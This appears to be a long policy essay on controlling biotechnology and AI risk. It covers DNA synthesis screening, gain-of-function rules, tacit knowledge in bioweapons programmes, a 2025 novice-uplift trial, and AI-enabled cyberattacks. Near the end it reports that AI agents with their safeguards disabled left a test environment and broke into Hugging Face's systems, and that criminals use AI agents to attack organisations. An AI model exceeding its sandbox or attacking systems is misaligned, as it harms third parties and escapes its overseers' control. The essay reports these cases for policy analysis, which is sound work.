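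Some researchers soon went ahead without the required approval. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a carrier for the DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost several federal grants and his position as a division head. The punishment was severe, but it came after he had treated the patients, and he had avoided the American reviewers by working abroad.

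NIH relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience. Nobody found that a recombinant organism had made anyone ill, and by the early 1980s the agency had exempted most common experiments. The precautions adopted at Asilomar fit Collingridge's advice quite closely, because the scientists could drop them once they knew more. Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists will give up something valuable for good, because these scientists never had to.

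### What Asilomar left out

The organisers were concerned with accidents and deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but it meant that the precautions were designed for researchers who wanted to be careful. Around the time Soviet scientists were discussing safety in California, their government was setting up a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Conditions on American research grants could not have affected that programme.

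The guidelines also did not bind private companies that took no federal money. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products made with recombinant DNA, opened two months before NIH published the guidelines. In 1977 members of Congress proposed several bills to cover everyone, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily, and they generally did.

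In 1977, without waiting for Congress, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city. Many biotechnology companies still settled there, so a binding rule was evidently not enough to drive the industry away.

### Lists of dangerous pathogens

American law barely regulated who could hold dangerous pathogens until the 1990s. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacist groups, bought plague bacteria by mail. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law under which officials listed certain pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and required laboratories to register before sending or receiving them.

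In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax bacteria, which killed five people. Congress then extended the controls to anyone who merely possessed a select agent, and required the government to vet each person with access. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before he could stand trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have had authorised access under a registration system.

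Controlling samples also assumes that anyone who wants a pathogen must get it from someone who already has it. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made poliovirus without a sample. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the result changed the policy debate, though it was not surprising because research from 1981 had pointed the same way. Other teams reported laboratory-made versions of the 1918 flu virus in 2005 and of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2018. Securing stored samples was still useful, but it was no longer enough to control access to pathogens.

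Congress once avoided the pacing problem by acting early, but the law it passed fitted the science badly. In 2004, when creating the smallpox virus was still very difficult, Congress made doing so without authorisation a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices. In 2006 the government's own biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the law.

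### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the argument turned to what scientists may publish. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus might acquire this ability in nature. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

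Leaving out the details proved impractical. Health officials in countries with outbreaks wanted them to watch for dangerous changes in the virus, but nobody had a system for sharing them only with selected people. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full. In March 2012 the American board saw revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to six in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

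The Dutch government tried to use export controls, telling Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and got one. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. As in Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption, the judges never settled whether a government may require a licence to publish science.

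Before anyone proposed controlling the results, two laboratories already had them and other scientists had heard about them. Deciding beforehand which experiments to fund made more sense, and in 2012 the US government began reviewing federally funded research on 15 select agents for possible misuse.

### The funding pause of 2014–17

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories reported a series of accidents. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread. People call such experiments gain-of-function research, although biologists also use the term for much harmless work.

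The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a committee to review such proposals before they were funded. The three-year pause gave officials enough time to design a review, but the committee considered only a handful of projects in the following years. Critics blamed a system in which the agency funding a project also decided whether it needed a review. Laboratories with private or foreign money could ignore both the pause and the committee.

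### The May 2025 order and what came of it

In 2024 the Biden administration combined its separate reviews into a single policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it.

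The White House's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write new rules within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months. The policy, released in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for work that could seriously harm society, for example by making a pathogen spread more easily or a vaccine work less well. It also forbids collaboration on certain research with foreign organisations that the government considers a concern.

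Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies started from a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy starts from the harm that research could cause. Scientists and their institutions must judge whether a project could have one of seven harmful outcomes and formally attest that it is not prohibited. A single independent board will handle reviews for all federal agencies, which should address the old complaint that funders were judging their own projects.

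A list of organisms is easy to follow, but it misses any that nobody has thought to add. A test based on consequences can cover new organisms, though reasonable people may apply it differently. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. The uncertainty has already delayed research, because some projects that NIH suspended in June 2025 as possibly dangerous were to stay suspended until agencies had worked out how to apply the policy. A cautious university may also turn down harmless research, since the order lets the government bar an institution from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

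### The gene-edited children of 2018

Conditions on grants have little effect on scientists who find money elsewhere, so control has to rely more on professional norms. The clearest test of those norms involved CRISPR, a technique that since 2012 has made it much cheaper and easier to alter a chosen gene. A child born from an edited embryo may pass the changes on to later generations.

*Trust in Science* describes the debate as beginning much as it had in the 1970s, with informal discussions leading to a published call for a ban on some uses and then to a conference. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

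In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, because the edits might have unintended effects and the parents had safer ways to protect their children from HIV. Several foreign scientists had known about He's plans beforehand, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none had made the plans public.

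Afterwards, He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he also wanted to edit embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not proceed.

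Through 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo, even though the technique is widely available. That is encouraging, but the norm against it may not be the only reason. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have healthy children by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so few of them need editing. Demand may grow if companies offer to improve healthy children, and by 2025 several American start-ups had raised private money to study embryo editing. A norm also works best on people who want their colleagues' approval. He Jiankui announced his results at least partly because he expected people to admire him for them, but someone planning an attack would not care what other biologists thought.

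### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Synthesis screening can catch people who ignore norms, because the DNA supplier does it rather than the customer. Suppliers that screen compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is a real person or organisation with a legitimate use for the DNA. When the software finds a match, a specialist usually reviews it, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The supplier can then ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

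Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech tested early screening software after the anthrax letters. In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That summer, Blue Heron and six other companies formed a group to agree on common practices. According to Epstein and colleagues, the companies wanted sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened, partly because they disliked the smallpox law.

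The companies then disagreed about how much checking to do. In 2009 two of the largest proposed a quick automatic comparison of orders with a list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date, with no human expert involved. This would have been cheaper, which mattered because the falling price of DNA left less money for checks, but critics said it would miss too much. The two companies dropped the idea within months. That November they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. The US government published similar voluntary guidance in 2010.

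### Why one careless supplier matters

A customer turned away by one supplier can go to another, so how well screening protects everyone depends heavily on the companies that do it worst. Careful companies also pay for staff and software that careless competitors do without. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it, and many are in countries whose governments have not yet considered screening.

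Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on biological security, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. Even then, up to 140 of the 700 would not. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a second goal of making it hard for malicious customers to tell which suppliers are lax. If such a customer had to choose at random, the first order would have an 80 per cent chance of reaching a company that screens, and at least one of two orders would have a 96 per cent chance. Refusing the order would achieve little by itself, but also reporting it to the police could end the attempt. Reporting therefore makes each careful supplier more valuable, so the strength of the system does not depend entirely on the weakest company.

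### Two tests of the system

In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers and that 36 had filled the orders. Voluntary screening was much less of an obstacle than its supporters had hoped, 15 years after the industry had agreed on common rules. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the experiment did not test whether the recipient could have made a virus. Some suppliers may have noticed what the fragments were and decided that the customer was trustworthy, so the result does not show whether software or human judgement was mainly at fault.

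A study led by Microsoft and published in *Science* in 2025 found that screening software could miss some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned, because the software recognises dangerous sequences mainly by their resemblance to known ones. The researchers told the software's developers before publishing, and most of the developers improved their programs. Afterwards the programs flagged an average of 97 per cent of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work. The study was done on computers, so nobody knows how many of the designs would actually have been harmful.

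The researchers left the sensitive details out of the paper and arranged for an independent organisation to share those details with scientists it had vetted. No such arrangement was available for the bird flu papers in 2012. This case was also easier than bird flu because the people who most needed the details were a few software developers rather than health officials around the world.

Google DeepMind has since worked on the same weakness at the design stage. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a prototype called SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. A supplier could use the mark to learn more about where a design came from. How much this helps will depend on how many developers of design tools adopt it.

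### From advice to law

The advisory board that later reviewed the bird flu papers recommended in December 2006 that researchers with federal money be required to buy DNA from suppliers that screen. The government preferred voluntary guidance because it was easier to update and did not require a new regulator. It first adopted the board's idea in 2024, as a funding condition due to take effect in April 2025. The May 2025 order then gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it will not apply in full until October 2027. If that schedule holds, the requirement will take full effect almost 21 years after the board recommended it. No administration or major company seems to have opposed screening in principle during that time. The delay came from a preference for voluntary measures and from one administration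 undoing another's work.

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal funding for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Earlier rules let suppliers vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

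Private customers are still outside the rule, as private laboratories were in 1976. This is a large gap, since *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

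The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would close most of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. It would apply to everyone who sells U.S. customers synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Inspectors would test suppliers at random with realistic orders, and courts could impose penalties of up to $500,000 on individuals and $750,000 on companies. To limit the burden, universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks.

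Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject, had become law by 12 November 2026. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January, though members can reintroduce them. In July, the House passed a narrower bill that directs NIST to carry out research and lead work on technical standards (Congressional Record, 2026).

Computer and software companies fought export controls, but leading DNA manufacturers are asking for regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by DNA manufacturers and by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers may be right, but they also have a commercial interest in regulation, since a law would make their competitors pay for checks that the manufacturers already carry out. Mehta and Hopkins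 (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that rules which large companies can easily afford may shut out small ones.

Other governments have been moving in the same direction at different speeds:

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | Issued November 2026, fully in force October 2027 |
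| United States | S. 3741 | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to American customers | Still a bill in November 2026 |
| California | AB 1864 | Gene synthesis companies and equipment manufacturers | Signed into law September 2026 |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
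| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Suppliers and customers, voluntarily | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public ones | Stalled by early 2026 |

The EU proposal has the largest penalties, up to 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue, although each member state would enforce it separately. New Zealand's bill stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which had little to do with screening. Mehta and Hopkins found no national screening policy in China or India, but some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, belong to the international consortium and say they follow its rules.

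Foreign companies would have to comply with a US law like S. 3741 to keep selling synthetic DNA to American customers, who buy roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's supply. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Reducing the risk from the other half would depend on the EU, voluntary screening and governments that have not yet acted.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

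Benchtop synthesisers could undermine this choke point because they let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises, without an outside company seeing the sequence or deciding whether to send it. The 2024 American framework covered the sale of these machines. The 2026 policy also covers their use, requiring new machines to block any job that NIST-approved screening software has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must check.

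California has also focused on manufacturers. In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) examined a version of AB 1864 that would have barred companies from making or selling benchtop machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework. The White House replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed the bill. Marchant's example of the American ozone standard involved the same problem.

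Biosecurity experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the federal policy, welcomed the policy but doubted that it would be enough. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories, but does not require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of funding.

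## Does access to the tools give people the ability to cause harm?

Screening DNA orders and guarding model weights keep tools away from people who might misuse them. How much this protects anyone depends on what those people could do with the tools. In biology, people with materials and instructions have usually still been far from having a weapon. Access to software tools brings people much closer to causing harm, because an AI model can now carry out much of an attack itself.

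### Skills that nobody writes down

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A recipe can include the instruction "knead until the dough feels right", but only someone who has made a lot of bread knows what that feels like. Laboratory work requires many such judgements, and a scientist who can't reproduce a published experiment may have to visit the people who did it first.

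In the 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that intangible obstacles of this kind have held back both state and terrorist weapons programmes. Her later book of the same name, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, identifies a lack of specialised knowledge as the greatest barrier, because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them. In a favourable review, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) notes that the book challenges the usual belief that the crucial stage of a programme is the early one, when it acquires what it needs.

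Some of this knowledge is spread across a team. One person may know the equipment while another remembers why last year's attempt failed, and they have to trust each other enough to admit mistakes. Good management therefore matters as much as individual talent. Secrecy makes all of this harder because people hiding their work can't recruit openly, consult outsiders or talk freely to colleagues.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, interviewed members of the Stony Brook team that made poliovirus without a sample and found that they relied on skills their laboratory had built up over many years of work on that virus. The published paper made the experiment look easier than it would have been for anyone else.

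### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had almost all the resources for making biological weapons that a terrorist group lacks. From the early 1970s, it expanded its secret biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it, with their own institutes, generous budgets and access to published Western research. The programme produced weapons, but slowly, and its large investment in genetic engineering seems to have led to few finished weapons.

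*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* examines a former production plant in Kazakhstan and concludes that success was "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Staff at the plant had instructions from an older military site that had already done the same work, but they still needed several years and help from experienced people from that site to get comparable results.

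Much of the trouble came from how the Soviet state organised the work. Security rules kept institutes apart, so scientists often couldn't learn from mistakes made at other institutes. Managers had to meet targets set in Moscow and had good reason to hide failures. The armed forces also competed with Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran many of the institutes. The country also had a shortage of geneticists because Stalin's government had suppressed genetics.

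The Soviet programme's history is weaker evidence about terrorists than it appears, because Soviet generals wanted weapons they could stockpile and rely on in a war, while a terrorist might be satisfied with much less. The programme is also a warning about states, since the Soviet government had enough money and patience to eventually overcome the obstacles.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a closer comparison. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive of any non-state group. The cult was rich, had thousands of members and had recruited science graduates. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread disease or toxins, but as far as investigators know it made nobody ill.

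Shoko Asahara, the leader of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, gave people jobs largely for their devotion to him, and his priorities kept changing. The man in charge of the biological work had some graduate training but little experience of what the cult wanted him to do. A small circle did the work in secret, so he had few people to learn from and few who would tell him that he was failing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that the obstacles that slowed large state programmes also slowed the cult.

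The cult did carry out a chemical attack in March 1995, when its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Its failures with biological weapons are more informative because it was evidently willing to commit mass murder and able to organise it. But it is only one group, and a better-run one might have done better.

Two American cases suggest that expertise is the barrier to deadlier attacks. In 1984 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon by contaminating restaurant food, but nobody died. So a small group can cause limited harm without much expertise. The anthrax letters of 2001 were deadlier, and if the FBI identified the right man, the sender had spent decades in a biodefence laboratory acquiring the skills that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

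### Kits, commercial services and AI advice

All these cases are more than twenty years old, and biology has become easier since then. Manufacturers sell kits that reduce a delicate procedure to a short set of instructions. Companies will make a gene, read a DNA sequence or carry out routine experiments for a fee, so a customer can buy results that once required a trained colleague. AI models might make biology easier still, because a beginner can describe a failed experiment to a model, or show it a photograph, and ask what went wrong. If the answers are good enough, the beginner will have less need for a supervisor.

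Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that access to the tools gives people the ability to cause harm. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her, she thinks AI and other new tools do not remove the expertise barrier, because they create new problems that take new expertise to solve. A kit is easy to use until it fails, and then the user has to understand what the manufacturer left out of the leaflet.

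By 2025, written tests seemed to support the view that AI can give people practical expertise they lack. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems that come up in laboratories. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, even though they answered questions in their own specialities and could search the internet. If tacit knowledge is what separates an expert from a well-read amateur, the model appears to have learned a good deal of it.

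### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could turn such advice into results. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

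The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Almost everyone involved in planning the study had expected more successes and a large advantage for AI:

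| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The observed success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Only nine people succeeded, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups practically equal. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The trial's finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that AI had no effect.

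The less strict measures mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing human cells and keeping them alive, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, each of 21 steps was reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the others. After seeing the results, they also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

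An improvement of that size is modest for one student but could matter across many potential attackers. In the earlier example of 1,000 potential attackers, the yearly risk was 9.5 per cent when one attempt in ten succeeded. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, the risk would rise to 13 per cent, and if it multiplied the rate by 2.62, the top of the range, the risk would rise to 23 per cent. These figures are an illustration, since the trial measured laboratory exercises and nobody knows the real success rate of an attack.

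One result also counts against the tacit knowledge argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because videos can show hand movements and what healthy cells look like, which are hard to describe. So at least some tacit knowledge can spread without personal contact, and it was spreading before AI models arrived.

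The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker in several ways. Participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. The trial made the work harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and received only four hours of training in using the models.

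### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

A test question states the problem clearly, usually in an expert's vocabulary, but a novice in a laboratory often doesn't know what the problem is. They have to notice that something looks wrong, describe it accurately, and recognise a bad answer from the model. Experts can discard a model's mistakes and use the rest. In the trial, the models often gave wrong answers on the task that involved assembling DNA, and the novices were ill-equipped to notice. Over the weeks, the people using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

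How much participants used the models did not predict their success at growing cells either, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Perhaps participants needed more practice at asking questions. Or the models may have already given them most of the help that words can give, and what they still lacked was manual skill.

Part of the gap also arises because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which have to work, and a beginner has a 70 per cent chance at each. The chance of finishing is 0.7^10, or 2.8 per cent. If good advice raises the chance at every step to 80 per cent, the chance of finishing rises to 10.7 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 34.9 per cent. Small improvements at every step can therefore greatly increase the chance of finishing. But if the beginner has a 5 per cent chance at one step and advice doesn't help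 with it, the chance of finishing can't exceed 5 per cent, however good the advice on the other nine. Laboratory trials include steps like this, while written tests mostly measure the steps that advice can improve.

Real steps are not independent, and people can repeat the ones that fail. Even so, the calculation suggests checking whether newer models help with the step where beginners fail most often, because that could greatly increase the number of people who finish. More help with steps that beginners already do well would hardly change that number.

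### What AI companies conclude about their own models

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run an eight-week trial. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

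These judgements are consistent with the trial. The trial measured how much AI helped an average beginner, while a company setting safeguards has to consider the most capable person who might misuse its model. Treating a model as having reached a threshold is also a precaution, and doesn't necessarily mean the company has shown that anyone could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic is assessing its own product, although a company that wanted only to sell more would have little reason to say its model had reached the lower threshold.

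Models have improved a great deal since the trial. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems, built for biology, that make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences and planning experiments, the tasks on which the 2025 models gave the novices poor help. People are also becoming more used to working with AI. Both changes should make the advice more useful, so the trial's estimates are more likely to be too low than too high for the models of late 2026. Neither change gives beginners the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Automated laboratories might make up for that, but their owners can refuse customers.

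### When the tool does the work

A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so an AI model can act as well as advise. A criminal can give it a target and let it search for weaknesses, try to exploit them, read the error messages and try again. Because the software supplies much of the skill, the criminal needs much less.

An accident in July 2026 showed how little human help such a system may need. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Carrier Management (2026), the breach took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks. OpenAI had switched off the agents' usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside an isolated test environment. A model with only biological knowledge could not cause this kind of accident because it would have no way to act.

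The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since seen criminals use AI agents in real attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports such attacks on organisations in several sectors since September. The attackers took software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so attackers can soon get better open models.

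The NCSC found that these attackers exploited familiar kinds of weakness, but AI let them work faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. An AI agent can find an exposed access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. For now the agents are easy to detect because they are noisy, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier. It thinks standard good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

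That is encouraging for a well-run organisation, but many organisations have neglected good practice for years because nobody exploited the neglect. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that AI has not "invented new ways to attack us". He expects AI to expose weaknesses that people have tolerated for too long. In effect, many victims had relied on attackers having limited time, and AI has removed that protection.

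Attackers may soon have more capable tools. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Good security practice that stops nearly all attacks in November 2026 may stop fewer once models this capable are cheap.

### A hundred thousand flaws

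AI is also increasing the number of known software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

Attackers have used only a small fraction of these flaws. VulnCheck lists 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, about 1.4 per cent of the total, and says that this share has stayed stable. Because the total has grown so much, a stable share still means many more exploited flaws. Google uses a stricter count and also reports an increase, with 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, two thirds more than in 2025.

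The number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of danger by itself. Epoch AI notes that organisations report flaws in very different ways, and that the Linux project alone added thousands of records after it changed its practice in 2024. Software also becomes safer when a researcher finds a flaw and a developer repairs it. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had used only about 1 per cent of the flaws discovered with AI. One of its researchers said AI was helping research more than attack for the time being (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By November, David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expected attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

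Defenders also have less time. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, a security company, reports a much shorter time, an average that fell from 72 hours to 24. The two companies must be measuring different things, but both found that attackers had become faster. A fix doesn't protect users until developers release it and users install it, and Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and find the flaws in older versions.

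### Why the distance is longer in biology

An attacker with a computer can fail many times and still succeed. If an AI agent has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into each of 500 similar systems, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of getting into at least one. It can make all 500 attempts quickly and at little cost, and the result of each is usually clear at once. Somebody working with living material might wait days or weeks to find out that an experiment has failed, without learning why. With the same 1 per cent chance per attempt and time for only five attempts, that person would have a 4.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

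Biological work is also harder to hide than hacking. It takes supplies, equipment and a place to work, and a DNA company may ask what an order is for. Testing a finished weapon would be even harder to hide. A hacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software and attack from another country.

The potential damage, however, is greater in biology. Most cyberattacks expose data or cost money, and their victims can usually recover, whereas an engineered disease could spread far beyond the attacker's intended victims. Getting from access to harm is a long process in biology, so fewer people can do it, but Bostrom argues that very few would be enough.

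There is good evidence that, for complete beginners, the path from access to harm is longer in biology. The Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo cases, the trial and the NCSC's reports all support this, although each is limited. The historical cases are few, and they would not include a programme that succeeded undetected. The trial's main result depends on nine people and on models from 2025. The size of the difference is therefore much less certain than its direction, and the difference could shrink quickly if AI and automation solved whichever step now stops most people.

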